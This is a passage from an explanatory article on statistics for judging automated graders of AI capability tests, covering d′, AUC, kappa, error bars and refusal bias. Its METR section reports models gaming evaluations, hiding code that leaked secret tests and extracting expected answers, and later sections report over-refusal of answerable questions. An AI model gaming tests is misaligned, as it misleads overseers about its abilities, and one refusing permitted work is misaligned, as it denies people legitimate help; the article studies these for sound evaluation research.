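As an alternative, the post *PSA* recommends reporting the hit rate at false-alarm rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes so that the low rates are visible. Its advice is for classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour in language models, a related task but not a capability test. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that confidently extracts a secret about one person in 1,000 and guesses for everyone else can have the same AUC, barely above 0.5, as an attack that does very slightly better than guessing for everyone, but only the first is a serious threat.

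Fixed rates also make graders easier to compare. If one team reports a hit rate of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, another team can test its own grader at the same false-alarm rate. Someone more worried about misses can instead report the false-alarm rate at a fixed high hit rate, such as 95%. The five-point grader does very poorly on this measure. It gave nine of the 100 competent answers the lowest score, 1 point, so it can reach a hit rate of 95% only by passing some or all of the answers with that score.

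Measuring very low false-alarm rates takes a lot of data. With 100 incompetent answers, the smallest rate above zero that testers can observe is 1%. The five-point grader's rate of 2% comes from two answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Even if a grader makes no false alarms, testers need about 300 incompetent answers to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. At ten minutes per answer, labelling 3,000 answers would take one expert 500 hours.

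More answers won't help if the labels are too inaccurate. Suppose a grader has a hit rate of 80% and a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the two classes are equally large and experts mislabel a random 1% of each. The measured false-alarm rate will be about 0.9%, nine times the true rate, because the grader correctly passes most of the competent answers that the experts labeled incompetent. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires labels with an error rate well below 0.1%.

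### The sampling error of d′

Another set of 200 answers would give a somewhat different d′ even if the grader stayed the same. An approximate formula for the variance, which Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, trace to Gourevitch and Galanter in 1967, is:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [n₁φ(z_H)²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀φ(z_F)²]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of competent and incompetent answers, z_H and z_F are short for z(H) and z(F), and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point. H is a proportion, so its variance is H(1 − H)/n₁. A small change in H changes z(H) by about 1/φ(z_H) times as much, so the variance of z(H) is about the variance of H times the square of that factor. The same reasoning applies to F, and the two variances add because the competent and incompetent answers are separate samples.

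For Grader A, H is 0.8, F is 0.1 and there are 100 answers in each class. The heights of the normal curve at the corresponding z-scores are 0.280 and 0.175, which give variances of about 0.020 and 0.029. The standard error is the square root of their sum, or about 0.22. Grader A's d′ is 2.12, and extending 1.96 standard errors on each side gives an approximate 95% interval from 1.7 to 2.6. Halving the standard error would take four times as many answers.

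The normal curve is low in its tails, so rates near 0 or 1 make d′ less certain. For the five-point grader, the standard error of d′ is about 0.20 at a pass mark of 4 and 0.32 at a pass mark of 5. If one more incompetent answer had received 5 points, F would have risen from 0.02 to 0.03 and d′ would have fallen from 2.05 to 1.88.

So a grader's leniency also affects what testers can conclude about its discriminability. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, gives an example with 14 positive and 14 negative cases. An observer with 10 hits and 4 false alarms has a d′ of 1.13 with a standard error of 0.50, and the 95% interval starts at 0.15. A more lenient observer with 13 hits and 9 false alarms has almost the same d′ (1.10), but the standard error is 0.61 and the interval starts at −0.10. From these intervals, a reader would conclude that only the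 first observer was better than chance.

With so few cases, the formula itself is unreliable. Suero and colleagues simulated 72 combinations of d′, criterion and sample size, with 20 to 80 cases in each class, and found that the formula severely overestimated the variance in some of them. They recommend an exact method from 1996, which calculates z for every possible number of hits and weights each result by its probability. For a grader with a true hit rate of 95% that marks 20 competent answers, the formula gives z(H) a standard error of 0.47, while the exact method gives about 0.31 if it counts 20 hits out of 20 as 19.5. Part of that reduction is artificial, because the adjustment caps z(H) at 1.96 however good the grader is.

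For small samples, Schwarz recommends complementing d′ with an exact interval for the odds ratio, which is the odds of a yes for a positive case divided by the odds for a negative one. His method treats the total number of yes responses as fixed. For the lenient observer, the interval runs from 0.61 to 369, and a ratio of 1 would mean no ability to discriminate. The method assumes nothing about normal distributions and gives a finite lower limit even when a rate is 0 or 1, but it can't measure the criterion.

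### Rates of 0 and 1

One way to keep d′ finite is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to every cell of the table of outcomes:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (n₁ + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (n₀ + 1)

The alternative that Wixted uses changes only rates of 0 and 1, moving them half a case inward. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two corrections by simulating thousands of experiments with a known d′. The log-linear correction usually came closer to the true value and always underestimated it, while the alternative could overestimate or underestimate it. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 with the log-linear correction and 3.12 with the alternative. For a very lenient observer with a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the alternative gave an average of only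 0.56.

Suero and colleagues used the alternative anyway. They cite Kadlec's 1999 criticism that Hautus had simulated unrealistically lenient observers. With either correction, d′ still depends on the sample size.

When a class is very small, the correction largely determines the result. *New improved gamma*, an article on how well people judge their own memory, notes that moving a perfect rate half a case inward gives 0.95 for 10 out of 10 but 0.90 for 5 out of 5. That difference alone changes z(H) by 0.36. The same could happen if testers checked a grader on answers from a weak model and a strong one. The weak model would supply fewer competent answers, so even if the grader passed every competent answer from both models, it could appear to discriminate less well on the weak model's answers.

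Hautus suggests collecting ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, because a rating scale gives several pairs of rates and they are rarely all extreme. If one category still produces a rate of 0 or 1, analysts can merge it with its neighbour. For example, if no incompetent answer had received 5 points from the five-point grader, testers could have merged the 5-point and 4-point categories and calculated d′ from the remaining pass marks without correction.

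### Intervals for the AUC

The DeLong method, published in 1988, calculates a standard error for the AUC from pairs of competent and incompetent answers. For each competent answer, it finds the share of incompetent answers that score lower, counting ties as half. With the five-point grader, this share is 0.99 for a competent answer that scores 5 and 0.25 for one that scores 1. The average of these shares is the AUC. For each incompetent answer, the method then finds the share of competent answers that score higher, again counting ties as half. It divides the variance of each set of shares by the number of answers in that class, adds the two results, and takes the square root to get the standard error.

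For the five-point grader, the AUC has a standard error of 0.026 and a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.91. The nine competent answers that the grader gave only 1 point account for almost half of the variance. Testers would do well to check those nine labels before relying on the interval, because a few mistakes by the experts would change both the AUC and its apparent precision.

The bootstrap calculates an interval by resampling. A program draws 100 competent answers at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It does the same for the incompetent answers and calculates the AUC of the new set. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the five-point grader, the bootstrap also gives a standard error of about 0.026. Its advantage is that the same program can produce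 intervals for d′, the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate or any other statistic. But it cannot supply cases missing from the sample. If the original set contains no false alarms, neither will any resample, and the interval for the false-alarm rate will run from 0 to 0.

To compare two graders on the same answers, the program should use the same resampled answers for both each time and record the difference between their results. Graders A and B have d′ standard errors of about 0.22 and 0.23, so the difference between their d′ values would have a standard error of about 0.32 if their sampling errors were unrelated. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, because the graders found the same answers difficult, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.23.

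### Related questions

The calculations so far treat the answers in each class as independent, but capability tests often contain several questions about one experiment, or several answers to one question. A misleading rubric can then make the grader repeat the same mistake, so ten such answers carry less information than ten answers to unrelated questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter for a model's average score on ordinary benchmarks. The usual standard error assumes that questions are unrelated. His clustered version also adds the product of two questions' deviations from the average score, for each pair of questions in the same group (cluster). If the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

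| Benchmark | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about shared passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM, mathematics questions in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H, questions about shared passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, but their ratios differ widely, so testers have to calculate the effect of clustering from their own data rather than apply a standard allowance. When all clusters are the same size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. MGSM has 2,500 questions in 250 clusters, so m is 10 and a standard-error ratio of 1.88 implies a ρ of about 0.28.

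Miller's figures are for average scores, but the same problem affects d′ and the AUC. Suppose the 100 competent answers that Grader A judged came from 20 questions with five answers each, and the incompetent answers came from another 20 questions. If the grader's verdicts on answers to the same question correlated at 0.28, the variance of d′ would more than double and its standard error would rise from 0.22 to about 0.32.

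An ordinary bootstrap draws answers one by one, so it ignores the correlation between answers to the same question. A cluster bootstrap draws whole questions and keeps all the answers to each, both competent and incompetent. Keeping them together matters because a lenient rubric may raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and those changes partly cancel in d′. If several questions concern the same experiment, the program should draw whole experiments. Even a cluster bootstrap's confidence interval is unreliable when there are only a few clusters.

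*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also treats repeated answers to one question as a cluster. Collecting more answers per question reduces the uncertainty from random variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

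## Automated graders compared with human experts

RAND has published two studies that compare automated graders with people on dual-use biology, knowledge that could serve both medicine and weapons. The first claims that a grader matches experts, and the second measures how much several graders' scores differ from experts' scores. To correct a model's test score for the grader's mistakes, a tester also needs the grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate on answers like those the grader will mark.

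### RAND's two studies

Persaud and colleagues used their grader to score answers from 11 language models. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest, and models with stronger general reasoning tended to do better. RAND's summary gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or ROC curve for the preliminary finding of parity with experts, so parity could mean only that the average scores matched. A grader that passes ten bad answers and fails ten good ones gives the same average score as the experts but disagrees with them on 20 answers. The team planned to cover more laboratory techniques and address problems in the rubrics, such as how to treat the order of steps.

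Dev and colleagues reused the questions from that study under the name BioTAQ. The set has 48 questions, each with a list of 1 to 22 grading criteria. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote the answers, and three biologists with doctorates graded them. A stronger model's wrong answers may be more convincing, so a grader's performance on this set may not carry over to the models that worry developers most.

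The other biology set, TwistDNA, is closer to a practical task. An AI agent tries to acquire a DNA sequence through a DNA manufacturer's ordering software, and a biologist scores the attempt from 0 to 6. Seven models made ten attempts each. The remaining two sets do not test dangerous capabilities. HarmBench contains 596 responses to harmful requests, each scored from 0 to 3 by how many of three people judged that the model had complied. PERSUADE contains 235 school essays.

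The team compared five ways of getting a language model to grade:

- Single rubric: one prompt contains the instructions, the scoring scale and the answer.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the grader judges each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
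- DSPy: software searches for the prompt with the lowest error on artificial answers.

Their main measure is the normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. On TwistDNA, an error of 0.038 is about 0.23 points per attempt. These are the errors with GPT-4.1 as the grader, followed by those of the comparison graders:

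| | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.134 |
| Metaprompting | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 | 0.131 |
| List of items | 0.144 | 0.086 | – | – |
| Criteria decomposition | – | – | 0.235 | 0.136 |
| DSPy | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 | 0.202 |
| Weaker automated grader | – | 0.129 | 0.346 | 0.286 |
| Nonexpert people | 0.187 | – | – | 0.159 |

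The single rubric was best or nearly best on every set, but some weaker models did better with separate calls. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on BioTAQ fell from 0.263 with the single rubric to 0.155 with the list of items.

In the study's main result, the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the comparison grader. On TwistDNA, the reduction was 9 points relative to GPT-4.1 nano, a cheaper model. On HarmBench, it was 21 to 25 points relative to Prometheus, an open grading model. Dev and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the older, weaker model underlying Prometheus.

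On BioTAQ, GPT-4.1 was also compared with three research assistants who had at most introductory college biology. The model's error was 5.3 points lower in a simple regression. When the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Even a clear win over nonexperts would not show that the model grades as well as experts do. That would require comparing it with individual experts, for example by scoring each expert against the other two.

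Errors this low may be near the smallest these sets can measure. Dev and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining disagreement comes from wrong expert labels and ambiguous questions, which a better grader could not fix.

### What mean error, agreement and kappa leave out

A grader can have a low mean error and still fail to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. On TwistDNA, four of the five models had an error of 0.188 with the DSPy prompt, and their average differences from the baseline grader matched to four decimal places. The prompt may have led all four to give every attempt the same score. Such a grader would have a d′ of zero, yet its scores would be only about 1.1 points from the experts' on a scale from 0 to 6.

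Mean absolute error also ignores the direction of a mistake and whether it crosses the pass mark. Suppose experts give 100 answers 4 points and another 100 answers 3 points, and the pass mark is 4. Three invented graders each misplace 80 of the 200 answers by one point:

| Grader's mistakes | Mean error in points | H | F | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a point to 40 answers in each group | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 140 |
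| Removes a point from 40 answers in each group | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 60 |
| Adds a point to 40 competent answers and removes one from 40 incompetent answers | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |

The tested model would score 70%, 30% or 50%, depending on the grader. Dev and colleagues also chart each grader's bias, which helps distinguish the first two graders in this example, but a developer with a fixed pass mark still needs the two rates.

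Many studies report agreement, the share of answers on which grader and expert give the same verdict, and compare it with the agreement between two people. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about detective cases, accepts its automated grader because the grader's agreement score with people was 87.4, compared with 88.6 between people. That comparison can hide a consistent bias toward strictness or leniency. Two people may disagree because each is sometimes stricter than the other, and these differences tend to cancel out in a model's average score. A grader with nearly the same agreement may make all its mistakes in one direction, which raises or lowers the average.

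Agreement also depends on how many verdicts graders can choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, measured agreement between automated graders and people using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate verdicts. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Merging categories removes some opportunities to disagree, so the higher two-verdict scores don't mean that the graders judged any better.

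Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for the amount that would arise by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each kept its own pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated. With equal numbers of competent and incompetent answers, Grader A agrees with the experts on 85% of them. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Grader B's kappa is 0.66, so kappa, like percent correct, barely reflects the difference in the graders' leniency.

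Kappa also changes with the share of competent answers. The next table compares Grader A, whose hit rate stays at 0.80 and whose false-alarm rate stays at 0.10, to a grader that fails every answer.

| Share of answers that are competent | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: agreement | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Grader A: kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Fails everything: agreement | 50% | 90% | 98% |
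| Fails everything: kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kappa is correctly zero for the grader that fails every answer, whereas that grader's agreement is higher than Grader A's when competent answers are rare. But Grader A's kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.21 only because the mix of answers changed, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the grader had become worse. A dangerous-capability evaluation that most models fail will produce low kappas simply because competent answers are rare.

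These measures still have their uses. Agreement and kappa can compare two experts without deciding which of them is right, and mean error retains differences in quality that a pass or fail verdict discards. They become much more informative when a study also reports how many answers each side passed, because the full table of outcomes then follows:

hits as a share of all answers = ½(agreement + experts' pass rate + grader's pass rate − 1)

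For Grader A on the evenly mixed set, the share of all answers that are competent and passed is ½(0.85 + 0.50 + 0.45 − 1), or 0.40. Half of the answers are competent, so H is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Grader A passes 0.45 of all answers, so the remaining 0.05 are false alarms, and F is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state whether they checked an automated grader against human experts, against another grader or not at all. If they used experts, they should give the experts' number and qualifications. The standard also asks for the level of agreement. Also reporting the pass rates given by the grader and by the experts would take one more line and would let outsiders calculate the grader's hit and false-alarm rates.

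### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

A model's observed pass rate contains both hits and false alarms. If a share π of its answers is truly competent, then:

observed rate = πH + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a grader has a hit rate (H) of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.05, and passes 12% of a model's answers. The true rate of competent answers is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 82 are competent, and the grader passes 74 of them. It also passes 46 of the 918 incompetent answers, so nearly two fifths of the answers it passes are false alarms.

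The result is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate when the observed rate is close to that rate. If the 5% came from five false alarms among 100 incompetent answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The formula gives a true rate of almost 12% with the lower figure and about 1% with the higher. If the grader had passed only 4% of the model's answers, the formula would give −1.2%, an impossible rate that indicates false alarms alone could account for all the passes.

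Weak graders also magnify any error in the numerator, because the formula divides by the small gap between H and F. With an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.40, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by five points, compared with about 1.2 points for the stronger grader in the example. If H equals F, the pass rate carries no information about competence and the formula is undefined.

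An approximate variance for the corrected rate combines the sampling variances (v) of its three ingredients:

v(true rate) ≈ [v(observed rate) + π²v(H) + (1 − π)²v(F)] / (H − F)²

Suppose the grader marks 500 of the model's answers, and testers estimated H from 100 competent answers and F from 100 incompetent ones. The corrected rate of 8.2% then has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 2.5% to 14%. About two thirds of the variance comes from the estimate of F, because most of this model's answers are incompetent. If experts labelled 400 incompetent answers instead of 100, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points. With the original expert labels, grading an unlimited number of the model's answers would reduce it only to 2.4 points.

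The correction assumes that the grader's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) are the same for the model under test as for the answers that testers used to check the grader. If these rates are the same for every model, the correction changes the models' scores but not their order. If the rates differ, the order can change too. Suppose two models both have an observed pass rate of 12%, and the grader's hit rate is 90% for both. Its false-alarm rate is 5% for the first model but 10% for the second, which writes more convincing mistakes. The models' true pass rates are then 8.2% and 2.5%.

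### Modelling a grader's bias

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a statistical framework for finding such differences. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, starts with a simulated example in which a researcher and an automated grader both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The model places each score on a hidden continuous scale, which cut points c₁ to c₉ divide into the ten possible scores:

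logit P(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ

φ = β₀ + β₁X

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). X is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human researcher, so 2β₁ is the gap between them. Shifting a grader's position on the hidden scale has the same effect as moving all its pass marks by the same amount, so the gap measures how much the two graders differ in leniency. In the simulation, the gap is negative and its 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) excludes zero, so the automated grader is stricter than the researcher.

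A gap near zero would not show that the grader is accurate, because a grader whose scores varied at random around the researcher's average would also have one. Even small gaps can matter. Dubois and colleagues describe a common rule under which the researcher could treat the graders as practically equivalent if the whole interval for β₁ lies between −0.18 and 0.18. But β₁ is half the gap, so at the edge of that range, a pass rate of 50% under the human would become about 59% under the automated grader.

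A researcher can compare models and check the grader in one analysis by adding the identity of the tested model to the equation. An interaction term between grader and model then tests whether the automated grader favours particular models, such as those from its own family. Other terms can test whether the grader prefers long answers, or separate random disagreement from consistent disagreement on certain questions. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data, so their examples show how to detect these biases but not how large they are in real capability tests.

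### When cheating counts as success

A program that checks whether an agent reached its goal can raise false alarms if the agent satisfies the check without doing the work. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has to deal with this in its suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which it uses partly to assess risks from autonomous AI.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates an AI agent's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent six times per task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%, so it measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the agent can work. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating,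 and several human reviewers check the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. If all of these checks miss a cheating run, it still counts as a success.

METR (2026) recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

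The estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, also depends on how METR scores such runs. The figures come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article. It relays results shared by an observer and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can operate by itself. These problems make the figures much weaker evidence than METR's own post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

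| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | – | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 13 hours | Over 270 hours | – |

Changing the rule more than doubles the estimate for GPT-5.4 and multiplies the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by at least 24. METR considers none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement, and it considers all values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

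Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure, which is the standard rule, assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and can underestimate capability if that assumption is wrong. Leaving the runs out avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. The right label also depends on which danger is being tested. An agent that breaks into a hidden test suite has shown some skill at breaking into software, but has not shown that it can write the required program.

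The formula for correcting a pass rate would be hard to apply here, because the false-alarm rate depends on how often the tested model cheats. The testing company Gray Swan found cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% among models in 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A false-alarm rate measured on one model could therefore be badly wrong for another. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so the rate could also change for the same model.

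Honest work can also pass an automated check without being good enough to use. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

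## Separating a model's ability from its readiness to answer

Even a perfect grader can only mark the answers a model gives, so a model that refuses a question, says it doesn't know, or habitually prefers one answer option can score low on a task it could do. If we treat the tested model as the observer, d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) can separate these habits from ability, but only if the test also contains cases where the right response is "no".

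An experiment on recognising AI-written text, which is not a dangerous capability, shows the difference between ability and readiness to answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports pilot work in which four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. With each of five prompts, every model called at most 16% of the AI messages AI, so all four looked unable to do the task. But the models also rated their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, so it had useful evidence but a very strict criterion for calling a message AI. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, so they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than the AI messages.

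### What a test must add

Suppose a test asks whether each of 100 laboratory protocols would work, and all of them would. Two invented models both say yes to 50 protocols and score 50%. Adding 100 faulty protocols separates them:

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Working protocols called working, of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty protocols called working, of 100 | 2 | 40 |
| d′ | 2.05 | 0.25 |
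| c | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Hit rate if c were 0 | 85% | 55% |

The faulty protocols should differ from the working ones only in the point under test, such as one temperature. Similarly, the requests in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* cover each of ten topics at five levels of harm, so the topic alone doesn't indicate how harmful a request is.

A task such as writing a protocol has no natural negative case, so evaluators have to count refusals separately. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that tests of persuasion have no common rule for handling refusals. Scoring them as zero measures how the model performs as deployed, while leaving them out measures how it performs when it is willing to answer. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, its score is 30% under the first rule and 75% under the second. The second figure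 measures ability on the whole test only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. Without that assumption, the model might have answered anywhere from 30 to 90 of the 100 questions correctly if it had attempted them all.

Evaluators can also check how often a model refuses when it has no reason to. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested models on questions with supporting documents, some of which had flaws that made refusal the right response. GPT-4o failed to refuse 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused over 60% of the answerable ones. If refusal counts as the yes response, those rates give a d′ of at most about 1.5 and a c of about −1 or lower. On the answerable questions alone, GPT-4o would have scored below 40% even if every answer it gave was right.

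Another way to isolate willingness is to repeat the same questions under conditions that should change nothing else, and then check that d′ stays the same while c moves. Telling the model how common positive cases are is one such condition. Under the equal-variance model, the ideal criterion for minimising errors is:

c = −ln(base-rate odds) / d′

If an observer with a d′ of 2 learns that 80% of the cases are positive instead of 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the ideal criterion c moves from 0 to −0.69. Laubrock tested how six open-weight models respond to stated base rates before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base models adjusted their answers by less than the stated change in odds, and most post-trained models adjusted by more, so an evaluator can't assume that a model will use a stated base rate ideally.

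Some settings that seem to change only a model's willingness to answer also change its measured ability. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, over 168,000 factual trials with three models. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion and also increased the AUC.

### System prompts and refusals

A system prompt can change how willing a model is to answer the same request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of clarity with three wordings per level. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones specified when to apply it, and the clearest also gave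 instructions for doubtful cases.

The analysis of d′ and c used 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones. HarmBench supplied 400 of the unsafe requests. The other 450 requests came from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look sensitive. Ten open-weight models received all 850 requests. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each.

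Gupta and Tanwisuth had a small language model label every response without seeing the request. Only outright refusals counted as yes, while clarifying questions and offers of safer help counted as no. The labels were noisy, since a human rater agreed with only 72 of the 105 that were checked. For each combination of model, priority and clarity, they calculated the hit and false-alarm rates with the log-linear correction, then used the usual formulas to get d′ and c from those rates.

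Clearer prompts lowered c, making the models readier to refuse, but had no significant effect on d′:

| Clarity of the prompt | Mean c | Mean d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.51 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.44 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 0.36 | 2.41 |

The prompt's priority had a less one-sided effect. Mean c was 0.55 with prompts that put answering first and 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Mean d′ differed by almost as much between prompts that put answering first (2.46) and those that put evidence first (2.25), but the direction of such differences in d′ varied between models. After accounting for the model and for clarity, priority explained 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% of that in d′. The study's title is therefore most accurate as a claim about how consistent the shifts were.

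For a model with a d′ of 2.37, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. On a capability test made up of the unsafe requests, the model would then answer 19% of the questions instead of 26%, although its ability had not changed. A response that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing to grade, as when the model asks a clarifying question. Across the wider study, prompts that put clarification first raised the share of such responses from 32% to 47%.

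The models differed from one another far more than the prompts did. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared were unsafe. The prompts still affected c more than d′ when Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on those 28 requests and on the ten fully tested models.

These d′ values measure how well models recognise unsafe requests, as inferred from their refusals. They do not measure dangerous capability, because the study did not test whether a model could carry out the requests. Their calculation also assumes equal spreads, but Cacioli found unequal spreads in all three models in the temperature study.

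### Varying the evidence for acting

Yes-or-no labels don't show how strong the case for a yes is. For *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (October 2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues built 1,880 questions and used a fixed rule to calculate that strength for each one. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a particular tool would be wise. The questions concern everyday physical knowledge, not dangerous capabilities.

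The rule represents a situation as a whole number v, with the goal at 0, and a tool as a change t. A very dry room has a v of −2, for example, and a humidifier has a t of +2. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the room to the goal:

evidence = |v| − |v + t|

The right answer is yes if the evidence is above zero. Many of the questions come in sets of four that cross two tools with two situations:

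| | Humidifier (t = +2) | Industrial dehumidifier (t = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (v = −2) | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| Dangerously wet room (v = +3) | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools and the rooms, so each "no" case closely matches a "yes" case. A model that always approves of humidifiers will get one of the two humidifier questions wrong.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

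P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(evidence − τ)])

The slope a corresponds to d′, because a steeper curve means the model's answers depend more on the evidence. The crossing point τ, the evidence level at which the fitted chance of a yes is 50%, corresponds to the criterion. Qwen3-8B had a slope of 0.44 and a crossing point of +2.78, so its fitted chance of saying yes was 41% when the evidence was +2 and 11% when it was −2. Qwen3-32B had a slope of 0.58 and a crossing point of +0.14, so its chances at the same two levels were 75% and 22%. The larger model was somewhat better at using the evidence and much readier to say yes.

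The study covered 44 open models. The data gave good estimates of the crossing point for 21 of those tested without step-by-step reasoning. Of these 21, 18 had a positive crossing point, so they approved actions less often than the rule warranted. The median model approved 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones. Size did not determine readiness, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Test settings also affected readiness, as turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered the crossing point of Qwen3.5-27B from +2.67 to +1.57 with little change in slope.

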